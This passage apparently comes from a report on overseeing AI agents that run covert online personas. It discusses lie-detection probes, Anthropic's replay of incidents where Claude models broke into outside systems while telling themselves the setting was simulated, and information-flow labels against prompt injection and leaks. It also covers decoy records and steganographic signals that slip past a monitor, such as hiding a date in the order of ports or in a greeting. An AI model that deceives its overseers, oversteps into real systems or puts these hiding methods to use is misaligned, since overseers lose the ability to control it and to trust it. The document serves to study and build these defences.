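These experiments assume that someone can label statements made in character as lies. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) doubt that this is always possible. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system consistently tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. An actor on stage says false things without trying to fool anyone, and a model that plays a liar may be doing the same.

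One of their examples comes from a test that others have used to measure honesty. The model plays a Secret Service agent who must tell the president whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described its ramrod posture and unwavering expression, as if writing a story. The researchers raise the same doubt about a popular test in which a model plays a trading bot and lies to its boss about insider information.

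A prompt may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then had great difficulty getting Gemini to drop the claim. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. With the role-play prompts from the honesty test, asking it to stop role-playing almost always worked.

The distinction hardly matters to the shipping manager, who is misled either way, but it could matter a great deal for a probe. With the prompt "You are Nora Weiss", the model may treat her career as its own, leaving the probe no conflict to detect. The prompt "You operate an account in the name of Nora Weiss" gives the model a clear reason to represent her career as false. This is an inference from the Qwen experiment, but overseers could test it with little effort, and they should retest a probe whenever somebody rewrites the persona's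 instructions.

Smith and colleagues consider whether to detect known falsehoods instead, which are statements that contradict what the model believes, whatever its intent. They think this may be promising because such statements are easier to elicit, but it still requires knowing what the model believes while in character. Labels taken from the chain of thought mark deception as honest if the model never puts it into words, so a detector tested against them may only have learned to recognise talk of deceiving.

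### Better results from small models

The most encouraging evidence comes from Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, who looked for a sign that a model knows the truth while saying something false. The measure, residual rank, treats the model's activations over a passage as a table of numbers and breaks them down into independent directions. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the strengths of those directions, from largest to smallest, then

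residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

The measure is higher when the eight strongest directions account for less of the total. Nyoma's idea is that lying about something known raises the measure by leaving competing structure in the activations.

To separate lying from being wrong, Nyoma trained one GPT-2 model to answer correctly unless a trigger word appeared, and another to always answer incorrectly. Residual rank was more than twice as high when the first model gave a false answer as when the second gave the same answer. Nyoma then asked three ordinary chat models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, to give false answers as part of a story. For every fact tested (18, 40 and 34 for the three models), residual rank was higher for the lie than for an honest answer to the same question.

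In a bluffing game, two of the models had to invent their own lies to win. The measure identified the lie in all 24 pairs from one model and all 11 from the other, and telling the models to make their lies sound natural did not help them avoid detection. Inventing a lie is closer to what a persona agent does than repeating a false answer that a researcher supplied.

But the samples are small. Eleven successes out of 11 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 24%, at 95% confidence. Most of the tests also compared a lie with an honest answer to the same question, and a monitor reading one of Nora's messages won't have that honest answer. On the smallest model, honest mistakes raised residual rank too, though on another model the ranks for lies, mistakes and honest answers did not overlap.

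In the story experiments, only the lies came with role-play instructions, the shortcut that von Klinski and colleagues removed. Padding the honest prompts to the same length did not change the result in one model, so length alone does not explain it. Nyoma also trained probes on one style of lying in one family of models and tested them on another style in another family. Their average score of 0.821 was well short of perfect, but it suggests they had learned more than a single prompt template.

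### Lies to the agent's own officers

Even a perfect lie detector would flag Nora's approved cover story. It would be more useful to detect lies the agent tells its own officers, since no mission approval covers those. The probe's training examples would need to include both true and false statements to the officers, and both true and false statements to everyone else.

| | To the officer | To the manager |
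|---|---|---|
| True | "I offered him €400 for a report." | "Freight rates rose last week." |
| False | "I promised him nothing," after promising a visa | "I work for a small consultancy." |

The probe should flag only false statements to the officer, but ordinary traffic will contain very few of them. If the agent always tells its officer the truth and mostly sends managers its cover story, a probe trained on that traffic could do well just by learning whom the agent is addressing. It would then miss every false report to the officer. Jayabahu found the same ambiguity with allies and rivals. Adding true messages to managers won't remove it unless the training data also includes false reports to the officer.

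The easiest way to obtain false reports is to tell the agent to write them. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a common method that counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gives the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judges correctly. Every lie collected this way follows an instruction, whereas an agent that hides a visa promise from its officer is disobeying. A probe that relies on signs of obedience to detect lies may therefore miss the concealment.

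One method in *Telling FIBS* (2026) elicits deception without instructing the model to lie. The researchers kept only questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that pushed it towards another answer. They sampled up to 16 replies per prompt to get honest and deceptive answers to the same question, which left between 197 and 601 questions per model. The paper reports that probes can catch deception that models never put into words.

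A service could adapt this in simulated missions by giving the agent a reason to hide an improper promise, such as a rule that any breach ends the operation, and collecting honest and false reports on the same conversation. The reports should come from the model that will run the personas. Some honest reports should admit awkward facts, or the probe might flag any mention of a visa as a lie.

These reports could be labelled without a theory of the agent's intentions. *Trilemma* (2026), where AI agents negotiate over who gets which task, counts a claim as false if it contradicts the agent's own information and the agent uses it to get its way or deflect a question. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that bargain on someone's behalf, uses checkable events in a log and separately measures how often agents misreport an offer to that person. For Nora, the report could be labelled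 by comparing it with the messages she sent.

If the log already shows that a report is false, the overseers have little need for a probe to detect that, though one could still help them distinguish a lie from a careless summary. A probe would be most valuable for questions the overseers cannot answer from the log, such as whether the agent had some other reason to favour one manager. But nobody has reliable labels for those questions, so training a probe on them would be harder than training one on reports that can be checked against the log.

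### Anthropic's replay of its incidents

Anthropic has tested several monitors on transcripts from three of the incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems. None of the monitors was running during the tests in which the break-ins occurred.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New blocking monitors for attempts to leave a test environment | Caught | Caught | Caught |
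| Cyber classifiers | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% flagged | Over 40% flagged |
| Auto-mode classifier | 66% of actions denied | 55% denied | 7% denied |
| Offline monitor that reads the reasoning | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions in the attack flagged | Incident flagged |
| The same monitor without the reasoning | About 50% flagged | No figure given | Nothing flagged |

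The blocking monitors did best, but Anthropic built them recently to catch this kind of behaviour and gives no false-alarm rate for them. They also look for an agent leaving its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. A persona agent is supposed to be on the internet, so its overseers would need to monitor a different boundary.

The cyber classifiers are meant to stop people from using Claude for hacking. In the replay, they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (small pieces of text) of the instructions, probably because the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise. They then flagged more than 40% of the model's turns, including many from before it reached the public internet. A single flag is enough to end a session, so the classifiers would have stopped both the attacks and the legitimate exercise.

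Auto mode would have stopped or redirected the model in two of the three incidents. After a block, Opus 4.7 generally left the real target alone, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. But auto mode denied only 7% of the internal model's actions. Anthropic suggests this was because the attack looked unusually like a normal hacking exercise, which the classifier was instructed not to block.

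The offline monitor, which uses Claude Opus 4.8 to review transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify its actions as causing no real harm. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. In the internal model's case, however, the monitor flagged nothing when given only the actions, and caught the incident only because the model eventually acknowledged the harm in its reasoning.

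One problem was that the model's doubts faded. Early on, Mythos 5 wrote of a website's defences, "smells like the REAL internet", and in the next step it wrote that uploading its package to the real site would be wrong. It then decided that the site was probably simulated. When researchers paused copies of the transcript and asked whether real systems might be affected, it said yes up to 88% of the time shortly after it had chosen the attack, but only about 15% of the time by the 250th action. A monitor that read only the later reasoning would have found little sign of the earlier doubts.

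The evidence had not become weaker. When other copies of Mythos 5 were shown each result without the earlier context, they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the attack, the model clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions. Overseers could check a persona in the same way, by showing each message to a fresh copy of a model that hasn't read the agent's explanation.

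Anthropic also used a tool that turns Mythos 5's activations into written descriptions. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model referred to a simulation, the descriptions contained signs that the environment was real. But the tool can invent things, and Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive. Such evidence would be even harder to interpret for a persona agent, because its work normally involves writing things that differ from what it represents internally.

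### "This is part of my cover"

Suppose an agent is about to tell a manager that a customs official at his port already sends it reports, and it writes in its reasoning, "Nora is a well-connected consultant, so mentioning a contact is part of my cover." A monitor that accepted "this is a simulation" from Mythos 5 could well accept that justification too. This is an inference, because Anthropic's test involved no covert personas.

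The excuse may be even more persuasive for a persona agent because it is often true. The agent will write something similar before hundreds of approved lies, so a monitor that sees it every day has little reason to flag the instance about the official. An over-eager agent could also persuade itself to make the disclosure without intending to mislead anyone, much as Mythos 5 seems to have persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.

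To catch this, a monitor has to recognise a bad argument for an ordinary-looking message. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) studies a similar problem: whether a monitor can tell that a technical argument fails even if its conclusion looks acceptable. The paper also notes that training a model against a monitor can produce reasoning that evades the monitor, so a service should not reward its agents for reasoning that the monitor rates well.

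If overseers set the monitor to flag cover stories in general, it would flag the mission itself, as the cyber classifiers did. Anthropic uses neither those classifiers nor auto mode in its cyber evaluations because they flag so much. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, programmers who had to approve every action stopped paying close attention, and they could avoid the prompts by using a setting that disabled all of them. An intelligence unit under pressure for results would probably ignore or disable a monitor that flagged every false name.

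Telling the monitor to ignore anything that belongs to the mission is no better. Auto mode had instructions to allow normal hacking exercises, and it let through 93% of the internal model's actions. A persona monitor with a general exemption for cover work could let the disclosure about the official through for the same reason.

### Checking against approvals the agent did not write

The monitor can avoid both mistakes by treating "this is part of my cover" as a claim to check. It should fetch the authorisation record from a store that the agent cannot edit, then look for an entry that covers the message. Nora's record lists her fictitious employer and ten years in freight, so the monitor can let those lies through. The record has no entry for a source at the port and forbids releasing anything from the agency's files, so the monitor should hold that message however sensible the agent's explanation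 sounds.

The monitor should not accept copies of an approval that appear in the conversation, since the agent may have misremembered them or an outsider may have planted them. It should also ask the agent to cite a particular entry. When researchers asked Opus 4.7 during its attack whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted it, and whether it covered a real company's working system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. A persona agent might instead cite an entry that doesn't quite fit, but the monitor could look it up.

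The results with and without reasoning suggest reading each message twice. The first reading would use only the conversation and the record, so the agent's explanation could not influence it. The second would add the agent's reasoning, which might reveal that the agent was planning to promise a visa or was unsure who it was writing to. Reasoning could be grounds for holding a message, but never for releasing one the first reading had held. Using both readings would produce more alarms than either alone, so overseers would have to measure the combined false-alarm rate.

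When the monitor holds a message, it should immediately send the agent the relevant limit. In Anthropic's experiments, a reminder of the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of cases when it came right before the next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after the reminder. A list of limits given at the start of a months-long correspondence may therefore have little influence by the time a manager asks for help with a visa.

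## Tracking sensitive information to catch exfiltration

If an agent posing as Nora Weiss tells a shipping manager that a tanker docks on a Friday, the wording doesn't show whether the agent read this in a trade newspaper or in a protected file. Information-flow tracking software records the difference by labelling each piece of information when the agent first reads it. The label stays attached when the agent copies, summarises or stores the information. Before a message goes out, the software checks the message's label against its recipients.

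### How labels travel

Researchers have developed the method mainly to defend office assistants against prompt injection, in which a stranger hides instructions in an e-mail or web page that the assistant reads. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels information by who may read it and whether it came from a trusted source.

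1. When a tool reads a file or an e-mail, it attaches a label. The permitted readers of an e-mail, for example, can be its sender and recipients.
2. When the agent combines information, only people who may read every part may read the result. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D another, only B and C may read a summary of both. Nobody can tell exactly which parts of its input a language model used, so its output gets the combined label of everything the model had in front of it.
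3. Before a tool sends anything, code outside the model checks that every recipient is a permitted reader.

In symbols, a message that draws on the items x₁ to xₙ may go to the recipients R only if

R ⊆ readers(x₁) ∩ readers(x₂) ∩ … ∩ readers(xₙ)

Reading a single restricted file would soon block nearly everything the agent wrote. To avoid this, FIDES can hide the file's contents from the model that plans the agent's actions. The planning model receives only a variable name, which it can pass to a tool. If planning requires information about the contents, a second model without tools reads them and answers, and FIDES can restrict the answer to yes or no.

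CaMeL, a 2025 system from Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, separates the two jobs more strictly. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that one model writes the whole plan as a short program, using only the user's request. An interpreter then runs the program, tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks a policy each time the program calls a tool.

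Both systems assume that the planning model is trustworthy, so they are better suited to an agent that a stranger might manipulate than to one with a goal of its own. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) does not make that assumption. Its software keeps labels and approvals where the model cannot change them. It also handles tools that read and send data in one step, such as one in its tests that opens a confidential ledger and e-mails it out. A check on what the agent has already read would let that call through, so APPA works out beforehand what label the call would produce.

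A persona agent also needs labels on its memory. If it summarises a protected file in its notes in March and reads the notes in May, the summary must still have the file's label. When several agents divide the work, as SOCOM wants, labels must also travel between them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that a group of agents can be vulnerable even if CaMeL protects each one, because one agent's untrusted material can reach another as a trusted instruction. In the paper's tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never when labels also travelled between agents. Sharing labels reduced task performance somewhat, though less with stronger models.

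### Security and lost work

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. The table gives their results with GPT-4o. The attack counts leave out cases that the researchers judged AgentDojo had scored wrongly, and the percentages are the share of tasks the agent completed without an attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
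|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Labels and checks, nothing hidden from the model | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The researchers labelled as untrusted every field that any of the attacks used, which makes the zeros less impressive. A service would have to guess which fields an attack might use.

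They also provide little evidence about leaks. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), CaMeL and a newer system resisted all 105 AgentDojo attacks even without policy enforcement. Separating the plan from untrusted text was enough to stop the attacks, so the result is not evidence that checking recipients works. That check is the part that matters most for Nora's agent.

Protection substantially reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. Averaged over the four environments, the unprotected agent completed 84% of its tasks and FIDES with checks completed 50%. The loss is smaller with better models. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%. Kravchenko and colleagues, who work for a software vendor, report that APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks and that no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

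Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, consider such comparisons unfair, because an unprotected agent in real use would keep asking a human for permission. Their own system, Prudentia, gives its planning model the rules so that it can plan actions that don't break them. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, they measured the share of tasks each agent could finish without human approval. An ordinary agent finished 24.3%, FIDES 50.1%, and Prudentia 59.1%. These results are a fair argument for using labels in a persona operation too, where reviewers have little time.

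But a persona's conversations are harder to plan than most of these tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues check CaMeL's entire program before it runs, so they can reject a bad plan before the agent sends anything. Nora's agent can't write a program for a friendship in advance, because each reply depends on what the manager has just said. Nearly every task in Nora's work would require the agent to choose its next step from what it had read, compared with only 5% of the office tasks in AgentDojo and more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks.

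### Clearing true information for release

An office assistant can follow a simple rule never to share confidential information with outsiders, but an agent running a persona sometimes has to break it. Nora, as a freight consultant, won't interest a shipping manager for long if she only repeats what's in the newspapers, so somebody has to decide which true facts from the agency's files she may reveal.

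Lowering a label in this way is called declassification. Kolluri and colleagues left it out of Prudentia because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, and they prefer that a human approve each message. APPA permits exceptions, but each approval covers one exact call and leaves the label unchanged, so the next message needs its own approval.

Britain ran a system of this kind by hand during the Second World War. In the Double-Cross system, MI5, the domestic security service, controlled German spies in Britain who had been caught or had changed sides, and used them to send reports to their German handlers. *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972) is an account that Masterman wrote for MI5 in 1945, after chairing the committee that supervised the work. A double agent needed months or years of mostly truthful reporting before the Germans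 would believe an important lie.

MI5 could not judge alone which true information was safe to send. It might reveal the site of an aircraft factory without knowing how much that would help a bomber. The Twenty Committee therefore brought MI5 together with MI6, the armed services and the home defence authorities to weigh the possible benefit of each release against the possible harm. It met weekly from January 1941 to May 1945, 226 times in all. Above it, the W. Board, which included the three services' directors of intelligence, was ultimately responsible. No message could go to the Germans without written approval.

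The process was slow and wasteful. If the Germans asked about the airfield at Northolt, the agent or a substitute would try to find out what a real spy could see there. The Air Ministry might then cross out three-quarters of the report. MI5 had to invent something to fill the gaps and get that approved too. Two officers analysed and filed all the messages so no agent would contradict what he had said before.

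Masterman had reasons to present all this favourably, because he helped to run it and hoped publication would restore confidence in the secret services. Still, he had access to the documents when he wrote, and he describes failures as well as successes. According to Norman Holmes Pearson's foreword, the Allies checked German intelligence records after the war and found no reason to doubt that the deception had worked.

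Nora's agent writes too much for a weekly committee to review. An officer could instead clear individual facts in advance and store each one separately, with its own list of permitted readers. Messages that use only cleared facts could then go out immediately.

### A port visit without its date

Suppose a protected file records that the tanker *Maribel* will call at Gdynia on Friday 14 May. The customs official who reports to the agency is one of the few people at the port who know the date, so naming it could expose him. An officer clears the fact of the visit, but not its date, for Nora's three managers.

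The agent then opens the file and drafts four messages to one of the managers. The table compares the system that labels everything the agent writes after opening the file with a looser one that tracks only the words and numbers the agent copies.

| Draft | Should it go? | Label on everything | Labels on copied values |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hear the *Maribel* is calling at Gdynia." | Yes | Held | Released |
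| "Baltic tanker rates rose again last week." | Yes | Held | Released |
| "She docks on 14 May." | No | Held | Held |
| "I'd keep my best people in Gdynia until the middle of May." | No | Held | Released |

The strict system stops the leaks but also stops Nora from talking about freight rates. The looser one lets her work but misses the hint about staffing, which contains nothing the agent copied from the file. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the strict system's over-blocking "label explosion", in which every piece of data eventually gets every label and the labels stop being useful. Reading more data cannot lift the restrictions, because under Kravchenko and colleagues' rules, like those of FIDES, new information can remove permitted readers but never add them.

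A better solution is to keep the date away from the agent. If the agent needs the file only to check whether the manager is telling the truth about the *Maribel*, the second model can compare his date with the one in the file and answer yes or no. The agent can then discuss rates and mention the visit without learning the date. APPA does something similar by giving the risky reading to a temporary copy of the agent, which can return only a limited kind of answer.

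### Harmless remarks that add up

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal the date if there are enough of them. A single answer halves the possibilities at best, but five can distinguish 32 dates, and May has only 31. A limit on each answer therefore has to come with a limit on the total.

Cleared remarks can add up in the same way. Suppose three officers, on different days, each approve a sentence about the *Maribel* because it seems harmless:

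- She will arrive after the crane repairs finish on 11 May, which leaves 20 possible dates.
- She will have left before the freight conference opens on 17 May. If the visit lasts one day, five dates remain.
- She will arrive on a Friday, and only 14 May fits.

Label tracking would pass all three remarks, because somebody has cleared each one for the managers. The leak would be even harder to notice if each manager heard only one remark and they later shared what they had heard.

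The overseers could keep a running list of the dates an outsider could still consider possible, and hold any remark that would leave fewer than, say, ten. This rule would stop the second remark in the example. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a more general method, using labels that measure how much an output reveals about protected information. Both methods work best for a fact with a known set of alternatives, such as a date. It is much harder to count how many remarks about a port, a job and a grudge would identify the customs official, especially when the manager already knows things that the agency doesn't.

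An agent's questions can also reveal sensitive information. Between 1941 and 1942 the Germans asked Britain's double agents about 288 airfields, stations and bombing ranges and, by the autumn of 1942, 354 factories and firms. In late 1940 they asked about defences and food depots, which suggested an invasion. By the following summer they were asking about rations, prices and food imports. MI5 concluded that Germany had turned to a long blockade, and told the army's Home Forces so in a memorandum in August 1941. This is strong evidence that questions can reveal plans, because MI5 drew the conclusion at the time and other intelligence supported it. A manager who noticed that Nora kept asking about Gdynia might reason similarly, so overseers should label the agent's questions too.

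### Paraphrase and silence

Some newer systems try to catch paraphrases without holding everything. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes software that keeps a list of the sensitive records an agent has read. If the agent then writes to someone whose status is unknown, a checker compares the outgoing text with those records, looking for paraphrases, selective deletions and coded references. This could catch the remark about keeping people in Gdynia, since the checker would have the date to compare it with. But recognising a hint takes judgement, so the checker will sometimes miss one or hold an innocent remark about May.

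Checks like these can slow an agent down. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes some tracking methods as impractical for agents that have to respond quickly. Delay is less of a problem for Nora, who can take three hours to answer an e-mail.

An agent's actions can also reveal what it has read. An agent that has read the *Maribel*'s docking date might suggest a call on 15 May, or stop asking about Gdynia the day after the ship leaves. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES does not prevent leaks through an agent's choice of actions, the timing of its messages or their length, so an agent could deliberately encode the date in any of these. Blocking such leaks would mean forbidding nearly all contact once the agent had read anything secret. The surest defence is again to limit what the agent reads.

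### Decoy records

A decoy record is a false entry, placed among real ones, that no mission needs. If it appears in a message or in an outsider's hands, something has leaked. For example, the overseers could add a file about a fictional tanker, the *Orsolya*, with a docking date and a contact address. They would keep the list of decoys where the agent could not read it, search outgoing messages for the ship's name, and watch the address for mail. If each persona's files gave a different docking date, the overseers could use a leaked date to identify which files it came from.

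No approval covers the *Orsolya*, so this alarm would rarely be false, and it would work even if the file's label had disappeared. But decoys are much better at catching bulk theft than a single disclosure. If five of 100 records were decoys, an agent that leaked 20 records at random would include at least one decoy about 68% of the time, but an agent that leaked one would pick a decoy only 5% of the time. Nora's disclosures are likely to come one at a time. A capable agent might also notice that nobody else mentions the *Orsolya*.

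Decoys can also do harm. An analyst might take the false date seriously, or a manager might repeat it to somebody who acts on it, so someone with access to the list has to be available to correct such mistakes.

The alarm may also come very late if the overseers cannot see where the information has gone. MI5 had the same difficulty with a deception in 1941, when it passed false papers to the Germans through the Spanish embassy to persuade them to bomb airfields instead of towns. It could not measure the effect until 1945, when captured German Air Ministry files showed that the Germans had believed the papers.

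### Watching the network exit

Overseers can also monitor the agent's traffic at a gateway where it leaves the service's computers. The gateway records the time, destination and size of each connection, even if nobody can read the contents. It can block destinations not on the approved list and raise an alarm when the volume is unusual. Nora's e-mails are short, so a 40-megabyte upload at night would stand out, but the volume alarm would miss a leak as short as "She docks on 14 May", which is no larger than an ordinary sentence.

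The British had a similar check during the war. According to Pearson's foreword, they monitored all wireless traffic, so if a double agent operated his own radio, they could check what he had really sent without relying on his word.

Anonymising infrastructure makes this much harder. A persona's traffic normally passes through relays that hide its origin. If the gateway records only the connection to the first relay, defenders cannot tell whether a message is going to a manager or to a stranger. Some relays also mix or pad traffic, which obscures how much the agent has sent to whom. Using Tor gave away the agents at AISI, but it would be unremarkable for an agent whose traffic is expected to pass through relays.

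The remedy is to record the traffic before it enters the relays. The agent would hand each message to a gateway inside the service, which would check and log the real destination before sending the message through the relays. The agent should have no other route to the internet. Because the log ties the persona directly to the service, the log needs at least as much protection as the conversations.

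A destination address is also a crude guide when many people use the same website. All three managers have accounts on the networking site that Nora uses, as do millions of other people, and messages to any of them go to the same address. The gateway therefore needs to record the recipient's account as well as the site's address.

### When the permitted reader is the wrong one

These checks can't establish that a permitted reader should have access. If one of the managers works for a hostile service, the agent can send him a cleared fact through an approved channel, and no label will show a violation.

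The Germans made this mistake with a double agent codenamed Tricycle. They trusted him so much that in August 1941 they sent him to the United States to build a spy network. They gave him a list of questions about three pages long, a third of it on Hawaii, which asked for sketches and exact details of the installations at Pearl Harbor. Britain and the FBI both had copies. Masterman argues that the list clearly pointed to Pearl Harbor as the first target if America entered the war, though he wrote this after the Japanese attack, when the connection was much easier to see. A label check in Berlin would have let the list through because Tricycle was its intended recipient.

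Labels are still useful after a service discovers such a mistake. If the log records which facts went into each message, the overseers can list everything the manager has received, including remarks that were harmless when they trusted him. They can then remove him from the permitted readers and work out whether he has enough to identify the customs official.

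## Hidden signals in ordinary-looking messages

The agent behind Nora Weiss, the invented freight consultant, can tell a shipping manager when a tanker docks by sending a list of public freight rates and hiding the date in the order of the ports. A label check can block a message that states the date, but it can't catch this list, because nothing on it is secret. Researchers call this kind of concealment steganography, and they have spent about forty years working out how much a sender can hide from someone who reads every message.

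### The prisoners' problem

In 1983 Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories imagined two accomplices in separate cells who want to plan an escape. They can communicate only through a warden, who reads every message and forwards it only if it seems innocent. The warden allows this because he hopes to trick one of them with a forged message, so the prisoners insist on authenticating what they send. According to *Imperfect Stegosystems* (Filler, 2011), Simmons' solution was a hidden channel based on digital signatures.

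According to *On the limits of steganography*, the story was a ruse to interest academics in a problem that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, for example, how many missiles were there but not where they were. Each side had to make sure the other's equipment wasn't secretly sending more than that. The overseers of a persona have a similar problem, since the agent has to tell outsiders some things and withhold others.

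Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, distinguish a passive warden, who only reads and analyses messages, from an active one, who also alters them to disrupt any hidden content. American postal censors were active wardens during the Second World War. They deleted the X's in lovers' letters, moved the hands of watches in the post, and replaced loose stamps. A monitor of Nora's messages is passive if it can only hold or release them, and active if it rewrites them.

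Unlike the warden, a persona's overseers control one of the prisoners, the agent, and can read its instructions and stored notes. But the warden knows who both prisoners are, and the overseers may not. If Nora posts her freight rates in public, the intended recipient could be anyone who reads them.

### How well a perfect reader could do

The ordinary material that conceals a message is known as the cover. Cachin, a cryptographer, measured the security of a hiding method by the relative entropy, or statistical distance, between ordinary covers and covers with something hidden inside. If C is the pattern of ordinary messages and S the pattern of messages with hidden content, the method is ε-secure when

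D(C‖S) ≤ ε

With logarithms to base 2, ε is in bits. If ε is zero, no test can tell the two patterns apart.

Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, describes how this limits a warden's error rates. The warden's verdict depends only on the messages, so ordinary and altered traffic cannot differ more in the verdicts they receive than in the messages themselves. Let α be the chance that the warden flags an ordinary message and β the chance that he misses an altered one. Then

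α × log₂[α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) × log₂[(1 − α) / β] ≤ ε

A warden who never raises a false alarm has α = 0. The first term disappears, leaving log₂(1/β) ≤ ε, so

β ≥ 2^(−ε)

With ε = 0.1 bits, an observer who allows no false alarms misses at least 93% of the altered messages, whatever test he uses. Wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary messages barely helps, since he can still catch at most about 10% of the altered ones.

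The sender's protection weakens with repetition because the relative entropies of independent messages add up. Ten messages at 0.1 bits each make one bit, and the guaranteed miss rate for the whole batch falls to 50%. With 50 messages, it falls to 3%. A real monitor may miss more than that, since it would still have to know what to look for. Wang and Moulin point out a related problem in one of Cachin's looser definitions, which requires only that the average divergence per symbol shrink towards zero. The total can still grow without limit, and the warden eventually detects the channel almost every time.

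### The square-root law

The square-root law limits how much a sender can hide in ordinary messages, called the cover, while keeping the same small risk of detection. For most known methods, according to Filler, a cover four times as large can safely hide only twice as much.

In Ker's simplest version, the cover is n independent bits and the hidden payload has size m. The bits that carry the payload equal 1 slightly more or less often than usual. As n grows, some detector becomes almost perfectly accurate if m grows faster than √n, but every detector becomes almost useless if m grows more slowly.

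The proof of the first half uses a detector that only counts. Suppose half of Nora's ordinary messages end with a question, but 70% of her messages with a hidden signal do. Each signal then adds an average of 0.2 questions to the total. The table compares an agent that puts a signal in one message out of 16 with an agent that signals less and less often, in line with the law. In the table, normal variation means one standard deviation.

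| Messages in the record | Normal variation in the number of questions | Extra questions, steady signalling | Extra questions, signalling that slows down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | ±10 | 5, from 25 signals | 5, from 25 signals |
| 1,600 | ±20 | 20, from 100 signals | 10, from 50 signals |
| 6,400 | ±40 | 80, from 400 signals | 20, from 100 signals |
| 25,600 | ±80 | 320, from 1,600 signals | 40, from 200 signals |

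After 400 messages, neither agent stands out. After 25,600, the steady agent's excess is four standard deviations, which would happen by chance only about once in 30,000 records. The other agent's is still half a standard deviation. So anyone who keeps the whole record and counts the right thing will eventually detect an agent that leaks at a constant rate. But if Nora sends 30 messages a day, 25,600 messages will take more than two years.

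*The Square Root Law of Steganographic Capacity* (2008) tested three hiding methods against four detection methods on digital images and found close agreement with the law. But Vlasov, in *Empirical validation square root law*, considers those results out of date because both hiding and detection have advanced so much since then.

A more serious doubt is whether the law applies to an agent at all. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises caution about results of this kind, since in some models the safe payload grows in direct proportion to the size of the cover. One reason for the difference, according to *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016), is that the sender may be able to write the cover. Nora's agent writes every word of its cover, unlike a spy who hides data in a photograph of a scene he didn't create.

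Filler argues that perfect hiding rarely works in practice because nobody knows the exact probabilities of realistic covers such as photographs. This argument is weaker for text from a language model, because the model computes a probability for each possible next word. An agent may not be able to use those probabilities to hide messages, but overseers shouldn't assume that the uncertainty that limits hiding in photographs also limits it in this text.

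### Why persona chat makes good cover

Filler gives the digits of π as an example of a useless cover, because they are known and any change is obvious. Similarly, Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023) note in *Information Forensics and Security* that changes to a picture are easier to detect in blue sky or an out-of-focus background than in sand, grass or trees, where neighbouring pixels vary a lot.

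A persona's conversation can vary a great deal and still seem natural. Nora can console a manager about his father, tease him about football or complain about her train, each in thousands of ways. If she writes a shorter message than usual, she may be busy, offended or tired. Her operators may also want her to be a little inconsistent, making typing mistakes and writing at odd hours, as a person would.

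Invented details give the agent even more freedom. If Nora were real, a monitor could in principle check whether her daughter was in hospital on Tuesday. Because the daughter doesn't exist, there is no true date to check against, and the agent can choose any day. A service could reduce this freedom by settling more of the persona's life in advance, including family, habits and holidays, and holding messages that depart from it. Someone would have to write those details, and Nora would be less able to respond to whatever a manager brought up.

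Progress in detecting hidden data in images may not help much here. The latest detectors that Barni and colleagues describe learn from many pictures with and without data hidden by known methods. A persona's overseers would have plenty of ordinary messages but probably no examples of the code they were looking for. METR's 2026 report on OpenAI's message boards doesn't show whether current models can signal covertly, because the messages it quotes are in readable English.

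### A signal of one bit

A hidden signal may need to carry very little information if the sender and recipient have agreed on its meaning beforehand. Suppose that Nora opens half her messages with "Hello" and half with "Good morning", and that one Monday she uses the greeting to tell a recipient whether the service suspects him. If the two answers are equally likely, each greeting is as probable that Monday as on any other day. The relative entropy between that Monday's greetings and ordinary ones is therefore zero, and by Cachin's bound a warden who never raises a false alarm always misses the signal.

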